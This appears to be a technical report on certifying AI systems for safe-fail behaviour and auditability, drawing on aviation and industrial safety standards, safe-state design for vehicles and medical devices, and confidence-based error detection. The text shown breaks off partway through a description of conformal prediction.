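# Certifying that AI systems fail safely and can be audited before their use is scaled up

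## How safety-critical systems are certified, and why learned systems fit poorly

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, railway signals and chemical plant shutdown systems. Before such a system enters service, its makers usually need to have it certified. Certification is a formal finding, made by a party other than the development team and based on stated evidence, that the system meets stated requirements within stated limits.

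Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data are now entering similar work. They drive cars, read medical scans and carry out tasks in software for users, and they are sometimes wrong in ways their developers cannot list beforehand. One proposal is to certify two properties before an operator lets such a system handle more cases, vehicles or transactions. Safe-fail behaviour means that harm from an error stays within a limit set in advance. Auditability means that an outsider can establish from the records what the system did, on what inputs and under whose authority. Both ideas come from older branches of engineering, where certifiers have long had to approve machinery they know will sometimes break.

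### The basic terms, with an autopilot as the example

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use an aircraft autopilot to explain the steps of traditional safety engineering. Suppose the autopilot has a mode that holds an airliner at a chosen altitude. Engineers first describe its environment: the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how they can fail. They then write requirements for what the autopilot should do in that environment, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range. Next, they look for hazards, or potential sources of harm, such as the nose dropping without a command (an "uncommanded pitch down").

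The engineers derive safety requirements from the list of hazards and check that the requirements address every one. They repeat this check because remedies introduce new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail. The engineers also specify how the autopilot will work, build it, verify that it meets the safety requirements, and assemble the argument that these steps were enough.

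The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, distinguishes failures, errors and failure conditions in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), usually cited as AC 25.1309. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. An error is a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or designer, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. If a stuck sensor causes a dive, the stuck sensor is the failure and the dive is the failure condition. A latent failure is one that nothing detects or announces when it happens. The closest equivalent in a learned system is a silent failure, a wrong output that nothing in the system flags as wrong.

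A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* describes the usual industrial arrangement, in which sensors detect a deviation, a computer decides what to do, and a valve or brake acts. A chemical plant can be made safe by shutting it down, but an airliner at cruising altitude cannot. Rausand notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. For an autopilot's altitude hold, the safe state is roughly level flight with an alert pilot at the controls, which is much harder to achieve than closing a valve.

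The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the approval holds. For an airliner, it includes the normal envelope in the flight manual and the turbulence, lightning and rain that crews can reasonably expect to meet. Approval covers a whole machine operating in such a domain. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. This is because hazards depend on the software's surroundings, so an altitude-hold program that could endanger an airplane is harmless in a simulator.

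Many industries bring all this together in a safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A common layout has claims, arguments and evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also adopts it. For the autopilot, a claim might be that no single sensor fault can pitch the aircraft down. The evidence might be tests in which engineers fed the system false readings, and the argument would explain why those tests cover the faults that matter.

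Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case runs from the start of development until the system retires. An airliner is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a crash-free test programme is only one part of the argument for its safety. They also warn of "paper safety", where people fill in the case as a form to approve what they have already decided to approve. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to write doubts into the case and require someone to either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

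### The worse the consequence, the rarer the failure

AC 25.1309 describes an acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with the US rule on aircraft systems. Its central principle is that the more severe a failure condition is, the less often it is allowed to occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
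| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more crew work | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

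The last figure has a surprisingly rough origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours. Checking the sum over every possible hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

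10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The famous number is a budget derived from two estimates and an assumed round figure. The FAA has kept it because aircraft that met it and the rest of the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service.

"Extremely improbable" means that a condition is not expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences of any one catastrophic condition is 0.09. Because the limit is a rate, the expected number rises with use, and would be 0.9 for a fleet of 10,000.

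The FAA does not rely on probability calculations alone. Its fail-safe design concept requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. They can use techniques such as backup systems, physical separation, crew warnings, and designs that direct a failure's effects to where they do little damage, but the FAA notes that one technique is seldom adequate. It also counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so installing two of everything is not enough by itself.

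Latent failures get special attention because they can go unnoticed until a second failure makes them matter. Designers must eliminate, as far as is practical, any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. If they cannot, one accepted approach is to multiply the failure rate by the time the failure may go undetected and keep the result below one in a thousand. A backup sensor that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

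### Software faults are systematic

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out. Valves age and wires chafe, and experience with thousands of them yields a failure rate. Rausand calls these random hardware failures and distinguishes them from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. Software faults are systematic. If the altitude-hold program mishandles a negative number, it will do so every time that number arrives, in every aircraft that runs it, and a second computer running the same program gives no protection against this fault.

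The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but for complex ones either nobody can determine all the states or there would be too many tests to run. No practical amount of flying could directly confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours either. Aviation therefore relies on what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. For airborne software, the accepted guide is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA.

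Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement for the altitude hold through more detailed requirements to specific lines of code, and to tests that check whether the code meets the requirement. A reviewer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements. Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. If the tests missed some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the aircraft. The rigour of this work depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. Assurance levels run from A, where a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it has no effect on safety.

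Other industries use similar levels. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, covers fields from process plants to railway brakes and medical devices. It has four safety integrity levels, each with its own requirements, and level 4 is the most demanding. If a system performs several safety functions, the requirements for the highest level among them apply to the whole system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

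IEC 61508 practice also has a measure that bears directly on failing safely. The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that are either harmless or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) ÷ (λ_S + λ_D),

where λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_D the rate of dangerous ones, and λ_DD the rate of dangerous ones that diagnostic tests catch. If 40 failures in every 100 are safe, 50 are dangerous but detected and 10 are dangerous and undetected, the fraction is 90%. But the measure covers random hardware failures only. A mistake in the program has no place in the formula.

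Certification thus substitutes process for measurement, and the best evidence on whether this works is the accident record. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the implementation met its safety requirements, although the methods in use are mostly code review, static analysis and testing. They attribute all the failures to an earlier step, where the engineers had the wrong safety requirements. Their clearest example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down. Its developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. On this account, the step from requirements to code is the strongest part of the procedure, and it is the part that a learned component removes.

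### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the altitude-hold code with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match examples, which here might be recordings of well-flown flights. The requirement to hold altitude within a range can stay the same, but problems start at the next level down.

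Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the difficulties in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network's detailed behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody writes it down as a list of requirements. Because the data also serve as the specification, gaps in them are hard to see. If the data contain hardly any flights in severe icing, a reviewer can call that an error only if someone has separately written down what they should contain.

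Traceability also fails, because a network's function lies in its weights, and a person who looks at one weight cannot tell which requirement it serves. The code that runs the network is short and performs much the same multiplications whatever the network is for. Structural coverage, which exposes untested code in an ordinary program, does not reveal what is untested in a network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

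It is also hard to predict how a neural network will behave on inputs that were not tested. Small changes in the input can alter its output in ways its developers did not intend. Conventional control software can switch abruptly at a threshold too, but an engineer chose the threshold and can test on both sides of it. Nobody knows in advance where a network's output will change sharply, and good performance on familiar data is weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions missing from the training set.

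Changes after approval are another problem for learned systems. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis, and most of the old evidence may still apply. With traceable code, the manufacturer can often establish this, because the links show which requirements and tests a change affects. Retraining can shift all the weights at once, so a correction for icing might change the behaviour in clear air, and there are no links with which to rule that out. Lee and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an application depends on another company's language model and the supplier updates it outside the application owner's control, so the safety evidence may describe a version that is no longer running.

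Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. A frozen network in an aircraft computer will repeat its mistakes, and every copy will make the same ones. Its faults are therefore systematic, like those of other software, and failure rates are unusable for it for the same reason. Engineers adopted a traceable process for software in place of failure rates, but a network lacks such a process.

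One could instead run the finished model on a large body of representative data and measure its error rate. The FAA leans somewhat in this direction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that a planned standard for airborne machine learning puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model, and it has asked applicants for evidence on expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data. Such evidence is valuable, but it holds only for conditions that the data represent, and the error rates it can demonstrate are many orders of magnitude higher than one in a billion.

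The aviation industry reached a similar view some years ago. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), prepared by a joint committee with the European standards body EUROCAE, examined whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the conclusion that these standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. The finding is more persuasive because manufacturers on the committee had a commercial interest in keeping the old standards. The committee's successor standard was still in preparation when EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) appeared, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect its first edition to cover only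 the less critical levels, C and D.

Some older certification practices remain useful without traceability. Engineers designing a fail-safe system assume that a part will fail, and they do not need to know why. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating learned components similarly. Operators judge the state of a nuclear reactor from a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without a detailed view of the core, and a simple guard could monitor a learned component in the same way. For the altitude hold, a conventional program of a few hundred lines could compare pitch and altitude with fixed limits, then disconnect the network and alert the pilot whenever the aircraft crossed them. Engineers could verify that program by the old methods. Investigators can also use a faithful log of inputs and outputs even when nobody can interpret the weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already includes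 data recording in its AI guidance, both for monitoring in service and for accident investigation. It remains an open question whether developers who cannot show in the old way that a learned system is correct can instead show that its failures stay within bounds and that its records are reliable.

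## What safe-fail behaviour means

### Making failure rare or making it cheap

The terms "fail-safe" and "safe-fail" were first paired in ecology in the 1970s. Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, compared two ways of managing a system that can suddenly collapse, such as a forest or a coral reef. They credit the pair of terms to W. C. Clark, who coined it at a 1974 meeting on the energy project of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis.

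A fail-safe policy, in their sense, tries to prevent any failure. Designers make the system strong and foolproof, and managers often act as if the probability of failure were zero. A safe-fail policy assumes that failure will happen and tries to make it easy to survive. One of their fail-safe examples is a flood-control dam. A safe-fail alternative would be to keep buildings off the flood plain and let the water spread.

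Jones and colleagues express the difference through a quantity they call liability:

L = C × p,

where C is the cost of a collapse and p is its probability. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cost €500 million, so that L is €5 million a year. A higher dam might cut the chance to 0.1%, which brings L down to €0.5 million. Moving most of the buildings might cut the cost of a flood to €50 million, and L would again be €0.5 million. The dam acts on p and the move acts on C. The two policies have the same liability, but on the day the flood comes one town loses €500 million and the other loses €50 million.

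In their model, an outside pressure, b, fluctuates around an average, and the system collapses when b passes a threshold, W. The probability of collapse, p, is therefore the area under the probability distribution of b beyond W. Managers can reduce p by damping the fluctuations or shifting the average away from the threshold. They can also leave b alone and reduce the cost of collapse.

A manager may also be able to raise the threshold, but Jones and colleagues warn that this can make the eventual collapse worse. In their simplest equation for such a system, the threshold is W = 2h³ and the drop at collapse is 3h, so raising the threshold eightfold doubles the drop. They chose the equation for illustration and caution that real trade-offs may look different. Their main real example is the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees in New Brunswick. After more than 25 years of fairly successful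 control, the managers knew that if the control ever lapsed, the outbreak would be much worse than the one they had started with.

Jones and colleagues do not recommend minimising L, because a policy that looks best for society on average can be bad for the people caught in the collapse. A certifier has the same reason to look at C separately. While the aviation table in the previous section sets a maximum p for each level of severity, a safe-fail requirement sets a maximum C for a failure, however rare. In *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) described the aim as design that is "safe (or 'soft') in the inevitable event of its failure".

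Engineers use "fail-safe" for almost exactly what Jones and colleagues call safe-fail. On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the brakes come on. Engineers call this design fail-safe because it makes a burst hose harmless, rather than because it prevents one. The FAA's fail-safe design concept also assumes that a part will fail. The engineers' usage is too well established to change, so this report uses "fail-safe" in their sense, which the next part defines exactly. "Safe-fail behaviour" is broader and covers any means of keeping the harm from an error within its bound.

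### Related terms

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications on automated driving often use "fail-safe", "fail-operational" and "fail-degraded" without defining them, and that the same is largely true of automotive safety standards. Their definitions depend on whether a system with a fault still performs its function, how well it does so, and whether it remains in a safe state. As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes them, a fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition to maintain a safe state, while a fail-unsafe system cannot maintain a safe state.

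Two more terms, "fail-silent" and "fail-fast", come from computing. They describe a component's output but not whether anyone is safe. Each case below fits only one term.

| Term | Behaviour when a fault occurs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Stops its function and enters a safe state | The cable to a railway signal snaps and the arm drops to "danger". Trains stop, although the line is clear and nobody knows about the cable yet. |
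| Fail-operational | Continues at full performance in a safe state | One of three flight computers sends a wrong value, the other two outvote it, and the flight goes on as before. |
| Fail-degraded, or graceful degradation | Continues at reduced performance in a safe state | An automated car loses a long-range sensor and finishes its trip slowly on side streets. |
| Fail-silent | Gives a correct output or none | A level sensor in a tank goes dead without an alarm, and the pump keeps filling the tank. |
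| Fail-fast | Stops and reports as soon as it detects an error | A payroll program halts with a warning at an impossible salary, after paying 400 people the wrong amount. |

A "fail-silent" component never sends out a wrong answer. The term is easy to confuse with "silent failure", which is a wrong answer that nothing flags and so nearly the opposite. For example, an image classifier that confidently labels a tumour as healthy tissue has failed silently.

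These labels are incomplete until someone says which faults they cover. The three flight computers are fail-operational for one fault, because the two working computers can outvote the faulty one. If a second computer then goes wrong, the system is no longer fail-operational, because the remaining two may disagree with no way to tell which is right. The best they can do is switch themselves off and leave the flying to the crew.

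Any of the designs in the table can produce safe-fail behaviour, provided the harm stays within the bound. The dead sensor would be acceptable if a float switch stopped the pump before the tank overflowed. But a fail-degraded car that crawls along a motorway might be worse than one that stops on the shoulder.

### Measuring safe failure

The closest thing to a standard measure of safe-fail behaviour is the safe failure fraction from IEC 61508, the share of a device's failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected. It limits what a device may be used for. Under the standard's usual route, a microprocessor-based device with no backup needs a fraction of at least 90% for a level 2 safety function and 99% for level 3.

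An engineer can raise the fraction by making the device less reliable. A valve controller that fails 1,000 times per billion hours, with all but 100 of those failures safe or detected, has a fraction of 90%. If the manufacturer fits it with a poor power supply that shuts the valve unnecessarily another 9,000 times per billion hours, those count as safe failures, and the fraction rises to 9,900 ÷ 10,000, or 99%. The controller still has 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, and the extra shutdowns and restarts carry risks of their own. A better controller with only 50 failures per billion hours, 20 of them dangerous and undetected, would score 60%, so the fraction on its own ranks it below the worse one. IEC 61508 also limits the rate of dangerous failures directly, so a manufacturer cannot reach a higher level by adding safe failures alone.

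It also gives full credit for detection, on the assumption that someone or something then acts in time. That is reasonable for a valve with an automatic shutdown, but an alarm that nobody answers would get the same credit.

A trained model's errors are systematic, so its failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong.

Suppose a classifier for medical scans makes 100 errors in a trial. Ninety are on blurred scans, which a separate quality check flags, and ten are on a rare tumour that the check misses. By analogy with the hardware formula, 90% of the errors are safe. A specialist clinic then installs the same software. The clinic has better scanners and sees far more of the rare tumour, so only 30 of the next 100 errors are on blurred scans and 70 are on the tumour. The safe fraction has dropped to 30%, although neither the model nor the check has changed.

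Developers can still report what share of errors their safeguards caught on a particular dataset, and a certifier should want to know it. But that share applies only to that dataset, and nobody can turn it into a failure rate without knowing what inputs the system will receive in use.

### Hard cases for the safe state

The definition of safe-fail behaviour depends largely on the safe state, the condition in which the system can wait with tolerable risk. A train can usually brake and stay where it is, although on a slope it also needs its hand brakes, because the air that holds the main brakes on leaks away in time. The correct safe state can also depend on what has gone wrong. If a train is on fire in a tunnel, for example, it should keep going until it has left the tunnel.

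An aircraft has to stay in controlled flight until it can land. Over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away, so the fallback has to be able to keep working for that long after the original failure. The pilot also needs enough time to take over. If the guard in the altitude-hold example hands control back at 10,000 metres, the pilot has time to understand the situation and correct it, but at 300 metres the handover may come too late.

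An insulin pump can harm its wearer whether it runs or stops. Too much insulin can make the wearer unconscious. If the pump stops, blood sugar rises, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours. Switching off is therefore a sensible response to a suspected overdose, but only for a while, and the designer has to count on the wearer waking up, hearing the alarm and having a syringe available. Continuing at a fixed low dose would avoid the rise in blood sugar, but would be wrong if the wearer's blood sugar was already too low.

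A medical classifier can abstain, which means giving no diagnosis and passing the scan to a doctor. Whether this is safe depends on how many doctors are available and how urgent the cases are. Suppose the classifier handles 500 scans a day and abstains on 8% of them, or 40, while the doctors have time for 25. The queue grows by 15 scans a day, and after ten working days 150 scans are waiting, which is six days' work. A six-day delay may be tolerable for routine screening, but for a suspected stroke it is as bad as a wrong answer.

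The last case is a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other software. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a flight, and a monitor halts it after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The user now has no flight. Databases avoid this problem by grouping steps into a transaction and undoing all of them if any step fails. That works inside one company's database, but not across an airline, a bank and an email account, where a cancellation may be final and nobody can recall a sent message. For such tasks, the safe states are the points between complete operations. A monitor that halts the agent at any other point needs a way to finish or repair the operation, unless carrying on would do more damage than stopping.

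### What a safe-fail claim must specify

These cases suggest what a developer has to state before anyone can check a claim of safe-fail behaviour.

A claim that a system fails safely must name the failures it covers. An insulin pump that shuts off safely when its battery dies may not respond safely when its glucose sensor reads too high. For a learned component, the failures named should include wrong outputs as well as crashes, and the claim should specify which kinds of wrong output no monitor can recognise.

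It must also describe the safe state in terms an outsider can test. For example, "every payment ends in a completed order or a refund" can be checked against bank records, but "the agent stops" is too vague to test.

Safe-fail behaviour also depends on how long the system takes to reach the safe state, compared with how long the failure takes to do harm, and on how long the system can stay there. The insulin pump might take minutes to reach its safe state and be able to stay there for a few hours, by the end of which a person must have taken over.

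The final item is the harm or inconvenience that the safe state causes, and who bears it. Most safe states cause some, often to people who had no part in the decision. A car that stops in its lane protects the pedestrian in front but endangers the driver behind. Jones and colleagues also point out that the burden of restoring a system may be separate from the burden of its collapse. Restoration could mean an hour on the telephone with the airline for the halted agent, or weeks of clearing a backlog for a hospital.

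A complete claim for the pump might read as follows. If the glucose readings stop or change faster than is physically possible, the pump halts within five minutes and sounds an alarm. It may stay off for two hours, during which the wearer must test their blood and inject insulin if needed. The expected harm is a temporary rise in blood sugar and a lost night's sleep. The figures are invented, but a doctor or regulator could dispute each of them, which they could not do if told only that the pump is fail-safe.

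### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

Road vehicles show how hard it is to write a rule that defines a safe state. When an automated car cannot or should not complete its trip, regulations have required it to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, which in practice means stopping somewhere. The framework standard in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) includes two very simple manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

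The word "minimal" overstates what such a stop can achieve. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows that the British standards body changed its definition of the term. In January 2020 it defined the condition as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June the definition was a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system brings about "in order to reduce the risk of a crash".

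Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the least risky option available may still be unacceptable. If a fault leaves a car able only to stop in a motorway lane, stopping there may be the best option, but few people would call that safe. Moving the car again is also dangerous, because the remote operator might lose the connection halfway, the car might swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving. In the 2023 Cruise collision, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options. They also note that a stop on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes.

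Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, and diagrammed what could follow for five of them, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. This evidence is enough to establish that such situations can arise, but not how common they are. They say that their ranking of the risks is only illustrative.

The word "minimal" also creates a logical problem. SAE International's J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique arguing that this makes the term circular, because a system always achieves a condition defined as whatever it can still achieve. For example, a car designed so that it can only stop in its lane would always meet the condition by doing so.

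The proposed remedy is to separate the attainable condition from the expected one. The attainable condition is the best the car can do with its automated driving system in its current state. The expected condition is what a working system should achieve, given the state of the road and the rest of the car. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane is the best it can still do but falls short of the expected condition, so the automated driving system has failed.

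The line between the automated system and the rest of the car is not always clear, and the Stanford critique acknowledges that brake actuators are an awkward example. The remedy is still useful beyond cars. A safe state has to be defined independently of what the system can do, because otherwise no failure could count as a breach of the bound.

The United Nations rules adopted in 2026, including Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, use the term "mitigated risk condition". One of the drafting changes listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The most likely reason is that "mitigated" is easier to defend, because it means only that the car reduced the risk, not that no better option existed or that the remaining risk is acceptable. An inspector can judge whether a car slowed down,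 stopped and switched on its hazard lights, but showing that it minimised the risk would require comparing what it did with everything else it might have done.

The new term is more accurate, but it leaves much of the safe-fail claim unspecified. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN performance requirements determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The proposed guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, which differ greatly in risk. UN News (2026) reported that the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer could still have to justify a bad stopping place. That requirement may not settle whether the place was acceptable,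 though. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that two earlier sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's regulation of 2022, say what makes a risk unreasonable without defining risk or safety.

The gap also affects what regulators will learn from experience. Manufacturers have to report cases where a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but a car that reaches the condition by stopping just beyond a blind bend would count as a success. SAE International pointed out in an April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the regulation does not require a report under this heading when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place.

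Rules for leaving the condition are also sparse. Kröger and Brettin cite the EU requirement that a car may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, but they found no provision for cases where the cause remains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a narrower rule for automated valet parking, does better. It requires a direct transfer to the minimal risk condition when the system recognises misuse or damage, and lets the car leave that condition if a driver takes over in manual mode. The rule can be this simple because the cars move at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas, where a stationary vehicle is seldom dangerous.

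Kröger and Brettin suggest applying the same reasoning to public roads. If stopping on a stretch of road would leave the car at unacceptable risk, that stretch should be outside its operating domain, even if the car can drive it well. A manufacturer whose cars can only stop in their lane would have to keep them off fast roads until they could reliably reach a shoulder.

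## How a learned system can detect that it is failing

### Silent failure

A safe state is useful only if something sends the system there in time. In conventional equipment, a fault often produces a signal that reveals it. Many industrial sensors report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A level sensor in an empty tank sends 4 milliamps, while a cut wire carries none, so a controller can tell them apart with a single comparison.

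A classifier can fail silently, without warning the rest of the system. Its last step usually turns internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the categories it was trained on. If a classifier trained to sort chest scans into healthy, pneumonia and tumour is given a photograph of a cat, the percentages still add up to 100, and it could output "healthy, 97%". It can be just as confident when it is wrong about an ordinary scan.

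A monitor therefore needs another signal that tends to accompany errors, such as low model confidence, an unusual input, an output that breaks a rule it should obey, or a poor past record in similar conditions.

### Rejecting the least confident cases

In selective prediction, each case gets a confidence score. The system answers the cases whose scores reach a threshold and passes the rest to a fallback. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rule for rejecting a case given the penalty for an error and the penalty for a rejection.

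Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The hospital sends the 1,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores to a doctor, and these contain 300 of the errors. Coverage is then 90%. The other 9,000 scans contain 200 errors, so the selective risk is 200 ÷ 9,000, or 2.2%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, those 1,000 scans would have contained about 50 errors, and the error rate on the rest would have stayed at about 5%.

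The doctor also receives 700 scans that the classifier had read correctly. The table extends the example to other thresholds, again with invented figures.

| Scans sent to a doctor | Errors caught | Correct readings rejected | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 380 | 1,620 | 120 | 1.5% |
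| 4,000 | 440 | 3,560 | 60 | 1.0% |

The last errors take many more referrals to catch because the classifier is confident about them. Going from 2,000 referrals to 4,000 doubles the doctors' work and catches only 60 more errors.

Where to stop depends on what an error costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that makes this cost explicit:

U = ((1 − τ)C − τE) ÷ N,

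where C and E are the numbers of right and wrong answers to N questions, and τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one earns. Answering every scan in the example then scores 0.05, sending 1,000 to a doctor scores 0.07, and sending 2,000 scores slightly less, 0.068. At τ = 0.5, where one error cancels one correct answer, the hospital does best by rejecting nothing.

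The result also depends on the choice of confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared several scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model. On a set of science questions, the model's error rate at 80% coverage was 36.9% when the score was the average likelihood of the words in its answer, and 27.1% when the score came from asking the same model to check its answer. On questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a score based on total likelihood did better, at 37.5%. A developer therefore has to find out which score works on the cases the system will receive.

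### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. If the scan classifier was right on 95% of scans and reported 95% confidence for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital could not tell which scans to send to a doctor. Selective prediction therefore needs discrimination, while calibration matters when someone reads the number as a probability, for example to set a threshold at "95% sure".

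A common measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a lower score is better.

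Developers can improve calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant using data kept out of training. Temperature scaling changes how confident the model appears but not which answer it gives.

The correction can fail on different data. Suppose that at one hospital, nine in ten of the scans that get 90% confidence are sharp, and the classifier is right on 94% of those. The rest are blurred, and it is right on 54% of them. Its overall accuracy on these scans is 90%, which matches its confidence. At a second hospital with older scanners, half the scans that get 90% confidence are blurred, so the same classifier is right on only 74% of them.

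Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call such a change in the mix of inputs a covariate shift. They list causes such as a degraded camera, more fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads being imported to Britain. The correct answers can shift too, when a new category appears or experts redefine an old one. To notice the loss of calibration, the operator needs either fresh cases with known answers or a separate check on the inputs.

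### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer.

1. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate, α, such as 10%.
2. The developer takes n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. The score for each case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction.
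3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, the system includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

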